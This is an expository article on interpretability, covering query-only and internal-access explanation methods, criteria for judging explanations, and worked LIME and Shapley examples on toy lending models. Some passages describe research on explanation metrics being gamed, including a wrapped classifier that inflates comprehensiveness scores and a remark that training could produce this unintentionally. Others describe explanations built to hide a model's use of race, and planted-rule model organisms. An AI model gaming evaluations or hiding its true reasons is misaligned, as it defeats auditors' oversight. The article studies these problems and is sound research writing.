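# Model-internal and post-hoc methods for extracting explanations from machine learning models

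## What is extracted from a model, and what the extractor may see

An explanation method takes a trained machine learning model and produces a readable account of why the model gives its outputs. Some methods feed the model inputs, record the outputs and build an explanation from the pairs. Others read the numbers inside the model. Researchers have worked on both since the late 1980s, at first with small neural networks and now with large language models. The field is called "interpretability" or "explainable AI", and its vocabulary is not settled. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived there. It adds that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two words the other way round.

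Lending is a convenient example because a refused applicant usually wants to know why and may have a legal right to an answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a judgment about a mobile operator that refused an Austrian customer a contract of €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that whoever runs such an assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might meet that standard, but handing over the algorithm does not.

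### A lending model small enough to compute by hand

A trained model is a formula whose adjustable numbers a computer has tuned on past cases until the outputs come close to the known outcomes. For a bank, the past cases are old loans, and the outcomes are whether the borrowers repaid. Most of this research concerns neural networks, in which the formula consists of simple units arranged in layers. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes each unit as forming a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and then computing an activation value from that sum.

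An invented lending network has two inputs, income and debt, both in units of £10,000. Hidden unit A computes income − debt, and hidden unit B computes 2 × debt − income. Each unit outputs zero if its result would be negative. The final score is 2A − 3B, and the bank lends when the score is zero or more. For an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000, A and B are both 1 and the score is −1, so the bank refuses the loan.

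The fixed multipliers (1 and −1 in A, −1 and 2 in B, 2 and −3 in the score) are the *weights*. Training set these, and they are the same for every applicant. The values A = 1 and B = 1 are *activations*, which vary between applicants. A *gradient* is the rate at which the score changes in response to a small change in another quantity. Here the score rises by 5 for each extra £10,000 of income, because income raises A, which has a weight of 2, and lowers B, which has a weight of −3. For debt the rate is −8. Training also uses gradients with respect to the weights to decide which way to adjust them.

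A large network is made of the same kinds of parts as a small one, but it has too many of them to understand by inspection. OpenAI's GPT-3, by now an old model, has 175 billion parameters, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. MIT News explains that the makers of a network can look up every weight after training but still have almost no hope of deducing what algorithm the weights encode.

### What an explanation can look like

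The network under study is the *target model*, and its one refusal supports several kinds of explanation. An *attribution* scores each input's contribution to the output. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives +15 for income and −16 for debt, which add up to the score of −1. A *rule* states conditions for an output. An exact rule for this network is that the bank lends whenever income is at least 1.6 times debt.

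Real networks can seldom be summarized in one line, so researchers often fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the target. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes an early algorithm, TREPAN, that builds a decision tree from a network's outputs on queried inputs. On heart-disease records, the tree made the same prediction as its network in 94.1 per cent of test cases. It was slightly less accurate than the network, classifying 81.8 per cent of patients correctly compared with 84.5 per cent.

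A *feature* is a pattern that the network represents internally. Unit B rises above zero only when debts exceed half of income, so "heavily indebted" is a reasonable label for it. In larger networks, a single label rarely fits a unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the usual reason, the superposition hypothesis that a language model has more features than dimensions, so the features overlap and each unit takes part in many. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks meant to separate the overlapping features by rewriting activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary.

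Finally, some methods produce *sentences*. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would flip the outcome, such as "The bank would have lent if your income had been £32,000." This is close to what the European court suggested. In more recent methods, a language model describes in free text what an activation contains.

### Timing, access and scope

*On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between when an explanation is made, what information it uses and which cases it applies to. The distinction is worth keeping because discussions often merge the three.

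A *post hoc* method works on a model after training. In intrinsic or ante hoc interpretability, designers instead make the model readable from the start, as with a short decision tree. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) argues for this built-in kind. It holds that an explanation deserves trust only if the model computes it before the prediction and then uses it, through some simple operation, to make the prediction, and that any other explanation risks being a rationalisation. It applies the same test to built-in explanations, some of which emerge alongside the prediction and play no part in it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, is also cautious about built-in explanations. It notes that some researchers had treated attention, a mechanism inside many such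 networks, as a ready-made explanation, but published studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether it is one.

The line between built-in and post hoc explanations is also blurry. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a decision tree too large for anyone to read. An algorithm can still produce a counterfactual by comparing two neighbouring leaves of the tree. This explanation is produced after training, but it is true of the model because it comes directly from the model's own structure. The truthfulness of an explanation therefore depends more on where its information comes from than on when it is produced.

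*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an auditor's access to a model on a scale borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and study outputs. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between, such as seeing some activations. Access to training data and documentation is classed separately, as outside-the-box access. Some writers also use "white-box" for models that are readable by design, so plainer terms are safer. A *query-only method* uses only inputs and outputs, and an *internal-access method* uses weights, gradients or activations.

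How much a query-only method can recover depends on what the model returns. If the bank discloses scores, the extractor can raise the applicant's income by £1,000, see the score move from −1 to −0.5, and recover the gradient of 5 by division. If the bank answers only yes or no, the answer is "no" at both incomes, and the extractor must keep searching until it flips at £32,000. No number of yes-or-no answers can reveal units A and B, because a one-line formula, income minus 1.6 times debt, would make identical decisions. An explanation can therefore match every decision (fidelity) without identifying what produced them (faithfulness).

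Scope is the simplest of the three. A *local* explanation covers one output, and a *global* explanation covers the whole model. Madsen and colleagues add an intermediate kind that explains one class of outputs. The gradient of 5 is local. With debts of £20,000, it holds only for incomes between £20,000 and £40,000. Above £40,000, B stays at zero and the rate drops to 2. The 1.6 rule is global. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer refused credit needs a local one.

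### Why "post hoc" does not mean "query-only"

A query-only method is always post hoc, because a model has to exist before anyone can query it, but post hoc methods can also use a model's internals. Lobet and Chiaromonte class gradient methods as post hoc because these methods explain a finished model, even though they use its gradients directly. Most work on the activations of language models is post hoc in the same sense.

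The confusion probably arises because a few techniques are so well known. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues illustrate post hoc explanation with three: SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs; LIME, which fits a simple model to the target model's outputs around one case; and counterfactuals. All three can run on queries alone. A reader who knows only these will take their weaknesses for weaknesses of post hoc explanation in general. Some are, but others come from having to infer the model's internals from its outputs, and a method that reads the weights does not share them.

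### From rule extraction to language models

The split by access is older than most of the methods it now sorts. In their review of 89 papers, El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first technique for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then interest in neural networks faded, and the topic revived with deep learning. The classification that stuck comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. One of its five criteria, "translucency", records how far a method looks into the network:

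- *Decompositional* methods write a rule for each hidden and output unit, then merge these into rules that lead from inputs to outputs.
- *Pedagogical* methods leave the units alone and learn rules from the network's answers. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik.
- *Eclectic* methods use some knowledge of the internals to help a learner that still writes its rules directly from inputs to outputs.

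In present-day terms, decompositional methods need internal access and pedagogical ones need only queries. More access did not guarantee a better rule. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume activations take discrete values, in the simplest case on or off. Under that assumption, the lending network's score is 2 − 3 = −1 with both units on, a refusal, and 2 with only A on, an approval. Under the extracted rule, the bank therefore lends when B is off, meaning that income is at least twice debt. The true threshold is 1.6 times debt. An applicant with £36,000 of income and £20,000 of debt scores +2 and gets the loan, but the rule predicts a refusal.

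Language models led researchers to shift their attention from rules to activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the main lines of work. The logit lens converts an intermediate activation into a ranking of words from the model's vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The paper's own method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two further copies of the target model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

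The table classifies some of these methods by timing, access and scope. Its entries for SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients follow Madsen and colleagues. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) lists SUBSET and KT as typical decompositional methods.

| Method | Form | Made | Extractor sees | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
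| Short decision tree | Rules | Built in | Everything | One output or whole model |
| SHAP | Attribution | After training | Queries | One output |
| LIME | Attribution from a local surrogate | After training | Queries and data | One output |
| TREPAN | Surrogate tree | After training | Queries and training data | Whole model |
| Integrated gradients | Attribution | After training | Gradients | One output |
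| SUBSET, KT | Rules | After training | Weights and activations | Whole model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features | After training | Activations | One activation at a time, from a shared dictionary |
| Natural language autoencoder | Sentences | After training | Activations and a copy of the model | One activation |

### Two open questions

Casper and colleagues think that reading a model's internals gives better explanations than querying it. Query results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Lobet and Chiaromonte add that when two inputs rise and fall together, as income and credit limit might, a query-only method can divide the importance between them in several ways and may not find the division the model uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends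 black-box audits, arguing that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, since one concerns the reasons for behaviour and the other the behaviour itself. But Casper and colleagues argue mainly from what each level of access makes possible, so an internal-access method could still do worse than a query-only one on the same model, as the on-or-off rule did for the bank.

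The other question is whether training all parts of a method together produces a better set of explanations. One rule or feature seldom accounts for a large model, so people use an *explanation set*: several rules, local models, features or concepts that together should cover the model's behaviour. They usually extract the members separately and then select or merge them, as decompositional methods do in their last step. *End-to-end optimisation* instead trains all the parts together against one final objective.

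Some of the newest evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, whose two halves train jointly, and it is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that all its measures improved early in training, but that long training could lower performance on some auditing tasks. The descriptions can also be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's account for general readers, one description cites a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. Chen scores usefulness and support separately; a single quality score could have hidden the increase in unsupported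 details.

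## Criteria for judging an explanation

A researcher who picks a score only after seeing results like Chen's could report the same training as progress or as decline. Researchers therefore have to choose their criteria before extracting an explanation, and choose them carefully, because a bad explanation can do well on any single commonly used criterion.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed the metrics that a computer can calculate without human judges. They found 362 publications that had introduced such metrics, more than 400 in all, and merged similar ones into 41 groups. Their framework, VXAI (evaluation of explainable AI), sorts the groups in three ways:

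- By quality: parsimony (the explanation is short), plausibility (it fits human expectations), coverage (every case has one), fidelity, continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs agree) and efficiency.
- By type of explanation: attributions, concepts, examples, surrogates and natural language.
- By how far the evaluator has to intervene. Some metrics need only the explanation and the input. Others require watching the model's outputs, changing its inputs, altering the model itself, or setting up a special case with a known right answer.

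Eighteen of the 41 groups of metrics in VXAI directly measure fidelity, while two measure coverage and two measure consistency. VXAI uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, or agreement with the model's true reasoning. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so they advise comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation.

### Fidelity

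Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity as one minus the average disagreement between explanation and model:

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(g(x), f(x))

An explanation's fidelity is how often the output it predicts matches the target model's output on the same input. The evaluator counts matches on cases that were not used to fit the explanation, which requires only the ability to query the model.

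Suppose a lender's model bases its decisions on income alone, and poorer applicants tend to live in certain postcodes. A surrogate rule, "refuse applicants from these postcodes", matches the model on 95 of 100 recorded applications, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. The evaluator then changes only the income on 20 of the matching applications and runs the model again. The rule's output stays the same because the postcodes have not changed, but the model reverses its decision in 16 cases, so the two now agree on only 4 of the 20. The rule predicted fairly well who would be refused but gave the wrong reason, and an applicant who believed it would move house rather than try to increase their income.

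An explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two inputs that always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, their predictions always match on real data. If the model uses race and the explanation uses a close stand-in for it, an auditor reading the explanation won't see that the model uses race.

Fidelity also depends on where the evaluator measures it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network. The mean squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point itself. Only 4.3 per cent of the test samples fell that close, so the overall figure mostly described inputs some way from the one in question. Burger suggests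 scoring a surrogate against a simple reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D is the mean squared disagreement with the target model. A skill of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. With a constant guess as the reference, the surrogates' skill averaged 0.742 overall and 0.258 near the point. Yes-or-no decisions also need a reference. If a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants, the "rule" that it refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95 per cent.

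The remaining disagreements between a surrogate and its model may be the important ones. In regression tasks, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely imitated a neural network but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) considers open language models that stand in for closed ones. Matching predictions or internal mechanisms did not guarantee matching attributions. For explanations of activations, the nearest equivalent of fidelity is the fraction of variance explained, which measures how well the activation can be rebuilt from the explanation.

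### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An explanation that names particular inputs can be tested directly by removing those inputs and checking whether the output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, gives the standard formulas. Let p(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted class, and r the words the explanation names.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

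sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, meaning that those words were nearly enough by themselves. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is 70 per cent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 per cent confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 65 per cent, sufficiency would be 0.05. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so readers have to check before comparing figures.

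This test catches the postcode rule. Removing the postcode from a model that looks only at income changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is zero.

Most attribution methods score every word, so the evaluator must decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either remove as many words as human annotators highlighted on average, or remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that the first option is awkward without human highlights, and that using a different cut-off for each dataset makes scores incomparable between datasets. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that scores are also hard to compare between models, because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. A score of 0.3 might be close to the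 maximum for one model and mediocre for another. The paper's normalised version corrects for this but takes a lot of computation.

A more basic difficulty is that a model cannot run on a missing input, so the evaluator has to substitute another value. The lending network from the previous section gives a score of −1 to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000. Setting the income to zero gives −12, a much firmer refusal. Setting it to an average income of, say, £40,000 gives +4, and the applicant gets the loan. "Removing income" can therefore lower or raise the score, depending on the value the evaluator chooses.

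Setting income to zero also creates an unnatural input. A bank's past loans would include few borrowers with debts and no income, so training did little to constrain the network's output for them. Similarly, deleting the informative words from "I like this movie. The acting is great." leaves "I this. The is.", which is unlike any review in the training data. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the odd input.

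Burger tested a common way of changing inputs, adding random noise, on five numerical columns of a census dataset. This produced physically impossible records 72.9 per cent of the time, mostly because capital gains or losses went negative. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help (73.2 per cent). LIME's own sampler, tested on a different set of columns, produced impossible records only 0.2 per cent of the time, but a separate check flagged 36 per cent of its records as unusual, compared with 10 per cent of real ones.

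Hsia and colleagues exploited the fact that inputs with words removed look different from ordinary text. They trained a detector to distinguish original texts, the highlighted words alone, and the texts without those words, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper returned the classifier's usual output for originals, full confidence for highlighted words alone, and zero confidence for the remainder. Predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews stayed the same, yet comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Training that rewards these scores might produce similar behavior without any developer intending it.

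The available repairs have their own flaws. An evaluator can retrain the model without the named inputs so that it is used to the gaps, but Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Another repair, EVAL-X, scores highlights with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. An explainer can get a high score by using the highlights as a code, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The highlights then reveal the prediction without showing any evidence for it. Hsia and colleagues reached optimal scores with simple codes of this kind, although EVAL-X was designed to catch them.

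Removing an input can also fail to show that it matters. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that if two inputs carry the same information, removing one may leave the output unchanged.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Editing incomes to test the postcode rule was a small example of counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the model's output on a changed input. Accuracy alone can flatter the explanation, because the reader may have guessed right without it. Researchers therefore ask for predictions both with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

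normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it does not help, and a negative value means it misleads. Suppose readers with no explanation correctly predict 10 of the 20 edited loan cases. Readers who trust the postcode rule correctly predict 4, so the gain is (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.6. If readers given an explanation based on income correctly predict 18, the gain is 0.8.

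Mayne and colleagues applied the formula to self-explanations, the reasons a language model gives in words for its own answer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 question-counterfactual pairs. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about runaway vehicles. Five language models acted as readers. Self-explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

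The result depends heavily on the choice of counterfactuals. Changing one feature at a time fails to test how features combine, while random word insertions and unrestricted edits tend to produce incoherent cases. A counterfactual too far from the original case tests information that the explanation doesn't cover. For example, an explanation that a hummingbird outweighs a pea isn't enough to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that answer also depends on how the model represents the weight of a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues instead paired each record with a real one that differed in at most two features, which avoids most of the unnatural inputs that trouble removal tests. However, features remain correlated in real records, so a postcode rule would probably do better on them than on cases where only income had changed.

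They then replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 percentage points of normalised gain (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5). The authors conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to a hidden reasoning trace might explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma 3 models do not produce one and still showed it. The advantage is small. Explanations from outside models already achieved gains of 28.0 to 33.2 per cent, against 30.2 to 35.9 per cent for self-explanations, so most of the benefit came from things that another model could work out from the question and the answer. Asking a model to explain itself requires only the ability to query it, so the experiment does not show whether reading activations helps researchers. Pando and CHIVE address that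 more directly by comparing methods with and without internal access.

An average gain can also hide bad individual explanations. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Gains also varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score was unavoidable, because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen3-32B, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8 per cent. The measured gain was 35.6 per cent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

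When an explanation is judged by how well it helps readers predict a model's output, it can score well just by containing the answer. If readers have to predict the same case that the explanation describes, "refused because income is too low" tells them the decision even if income played no part in it. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by showing readers only the explanation of the original case, not of the case they have to predict. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, use a stricter procedure for concept-based explanations. Readers first learn the task, sometimes with an overview of the important concepts. They then study examples with the model's predictions and explanations, and finally predict the model's output on new examples without explanations. The score is the share of correct predictions. The readers in this study were also language models, which allowed 24,560 experimental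 settings at a cost of about $7. *ConSim* presents this as an approximation to studies with people, not a replacement.

### Agreement with a planted ground truth

Removal tests and simulatability infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. An evaluator who wants to check the reasons directly can build a model that has known ones. The online VXAI catalogue of DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky works, lists linear models, decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights as suitable test cases. If the explanation names inputs, two scores apply:

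precision = share of the named inputs that the model really uses

recall = share of the inputs the model really uses that the explanation names

For the lending model that uses only income, an explanation that lists only postcode has zero precision and zero recall. One that lists all ten fields of the application form has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, so neither measure is very informative alone. If an explanation gives numerical scores, evaluators can calculate their mean squared error against the true contributions. For language models, researchers train a planted-behaviour model, also called a model organism, to follow a hidden rule, then check whether an explanation method finds the rule.

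Testing an explanation method on models with a planted rule comes closest to a direct test of faithfulness, but only for those models. A planted rule may be simpler and easier to find than anything ordinary training produces, and a method tuned on such models may do worse elsewhere. When the rule is trained into a network rather than built in by hand, training fixes the network's behaviour, but the network may still implement the rule through a correlated input that the experimenter did not have in mind.

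Human annotations are a much weaker kind of ground truth. The most popular of the 41 VXAI groups, with 119 references, tests explanations against datasets with known answers, but in many of these datasets the answers are what people marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues object that a model may not use the same evidence as a person. If the model relies on the background of a photograph, an accurate explanation scores poorly, while a method that always highlights the centre of the image can score well.

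### Coverage, size and stability

Coverage and size are further criteria for judging a set of explanations. Coverage is the share of all cases to which at least one explanation applies. Size is usually the number of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani also count the conditions in the longest rule and measure overlap, which is how often more than one rule applies to the same case, because overlapping rules may give conflicting answers.

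Coverage and fidelity should be reported together. An explanation of the lending network, whose true threshold is an income of 1.6 times debt, might state only that the bank refuses applicants whose income is below their debt and lends to those whose income is at least twice their debt. Both rules are always right, but if 40 of 100 applicants have incomes between one and two times their debt, coverage is only 60 per cent. The rules omit the borderline applicants, who most need an explanation. Adding "otherwise, refuse" raises coverage to 100 per cent but explains nothing new. Small size is just as easy to achieve, for example with the single rule "refuse everyone".

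Stability is whether an explanation stays the same when it should. The evaluator can repeat the extraction with a new random sample, or explain two nearly identical inputs, and compare the results. Burger repeated the extraction for 250 people in the census data, using LIME's fitting procedure with samples of real records. A second sample from the same neighbourhood gave the same average error to five decimal places, but the most important feature changed for 8 per cent of people. When he shuffled the columns of the sample independently, the most important feature changed for 20.4 per cent, again with almost no change in error. Two surrogates of equal fidelity could therefore give a refused applicant different main reasons. Neither reason is necessarily wrong, since a straight-line approximation can pick out different parts of a curved model. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation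 is correct, since a method that always gave the postcode as the main reason would be perfectly stable.

### Plausibility and usefulness to a person

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a reader. It is separate from faithfulness because the reader compares the explanation with the world, whereas faithfulness depends on the model. If a loan model relied on the hour an application arrived, a faithful explanation would look absurd and a false one about income would look sensible. Dembinsky and colleagues add that someone who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault.

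An explanation that seems more plausible to people can be less faithful to the model. DeYoung and colleagues compared attributions from attention and from LIME for the same classifier of film reviews. Attention agreed better with the words that people had highlighted, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, which means the words it selected mattered more to the classifier. For generated text, separate measures of confabulation check for unsupported details.

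*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as a third dimension beside faithfulness and plausibility. Measuring utility requires a task with right and wrong outcomes, such as deciding which of a model's answers to accept, and a comparison group without explanations. The task must include cases in which the model is wrong, because otherwise any text that persuades people to agree with the model will improve their results.

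People's trust in a model is a poor measure of how good an explanation of it is. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, and produced three explanations of it with fidelities between 97.3 and 98.9 per cent. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the explanations. Of those who saw the model, 9.1 per cent would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88 per cent of those whose explanation left out race and gender and mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is very large. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its model predicted exam results from race and gender alone and was 93.7 per cent accurate, because results in the data differed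 so much between groups. The junk explanations also displayed all the features the model ignored, as though it had used them. Lakkaraju and Bastani offer a better standard, under which an explanation is misleading if it causes people to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one.

A useful comparison may also need a group that sees the raw evidence. In a fact-checking study that Sun reports, people generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable. An explanation that helps more than no information might add little for someone who already has the evidence.

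### Choosing criteria for a purpose

Measures that share a name, such as faithfulness, are not interchangeable. Sun describes experiments that trained language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for their written reasoning, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other measures. Dembinsky and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that optimise a metric when producing an explanation, as many counterfactual and surrogate methods do. That metric is no longer an independent test, so a careful evaluator uses at least one criterion that the method did not optimise.

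The choice then depends on what somebody wants the explanation for.

| Purpose | Main criterion | Check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the model's decisions with something simpler | Fidelity on unseen cases | A constant guess, and fidelity near the cases that matter |
| Find which words or fields an output depended on | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Random highlights, and more than one way of replacing inputs |
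| Tell an applicant what would change the decision | Counterfactual simulatability | Predictions without the explanation, and edits to one input at a time |
| Compare extraction methods before relying on one | Agreement with a planted ground truth | Precision together with recall, and results on ordinary models |
| Describe a whole model with a set of rules | Coverage and size | Fidelity on the covered cases, without a catch-all rule |
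| Give the same person the same reason twice | Stability | Faithfulness, since a wrong reason can be stable |
| Make an explanation easy to accept and understand | Plausibility | Faithfulness, by a test that involves no human opinion |
| Help a person catch the model's mistakes | Performance on the task | Cases where the model is wrong, and a group that sees only the evidence |

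## Explaining simple models from queries and from their structure

A small decision tree is a good test case for explanation methods because researchers can list all its possible inputs and work out the exact answer to a question about it. They can then apply a query-only method and an internal-access method to the same decision and check both against that answer.

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they are an existing customer (A), whether they have a steady income (B) and whether they have a guarantor (C). The tree checks A first. If A = 1, it returns B, so existing customers get a loan if their income is steady. If A = 0, it returns C, so new customers need a guarantor. Each fact is true of half of all applicants, independently of the others, so half of all applicants get a loan. One applicant is an existing customer with a steady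 income and no guarantor (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0), so the tree returns 1 and the bank lends.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case by simple yes-or-no components, such as whether each word of a text or each patch of an image is present. The model itself may use quite different inputs.
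2. Make several thousand altered copies of the case by switching off randomly chosen components.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy z a weight for its nearness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²). D is the distance between the two, and the user sets the width σ.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K components. A lasso regression, which pushes small coefficients to zero, chooses the components, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

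The fit minimises the weighted squared disagreement with the target model f:

loss = sum over copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The bank's tree has only eight possible applicants, so LIME can query all of them. For each one, it records which facts match those of the applicant in question. With D² as the number of mismatches and σ² at about 0.72, each mismatch divides the weight by four. The fitted line is then

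output ≈ −0.28 + 0.6 × (A matches) + 0.8 × (B matches) − 0.2 × (C matches)

If K is 2, C drops out, leaving "existing customer" and "steady income", the two facts the tree checked. With a very large σ, all eight applicants count equally and the coefficients become 0, 0.5 and −0.5. LIME then lists the steady income and the missing guarantor, but leaves out that the applicant is an existing customer. The line also gives this applicant a score of 0.5, although the tree's output was 1. Changing σ, which the user sets, can therefore change the explanation even though the tree stays the same.

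LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on unseen posts. One explanation highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. This problem was not apparent from the accuracy. A user needs several such explanations to judge a whole model, and the same paper proposes a way to choose them.

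The form of the explanation creates two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of image patches cannot explain the label, because no single patch is responsible for it. And if the model's output curves sharply even near the case being explained, no straight line will fit it well. Speed depends mostly on the target model. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction from Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes.

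### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. For the bank's applicant, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A *coalition* S is a set of features whose values are known. Its value, v(S), is the expected output when only those features are known. If the bank knows only that the applicant has a steady income, the applicant is equally likely to be an existing customer, who would get the loan, or a new customer, who would get it half the time. The expected output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

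| Known facts about the applicant | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.25 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

To find a feature's share, reveal the three facts one at a time and credit each with the change it causes in the expected output. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all six orders. For M features, the formula is

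φᵢ = sum over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

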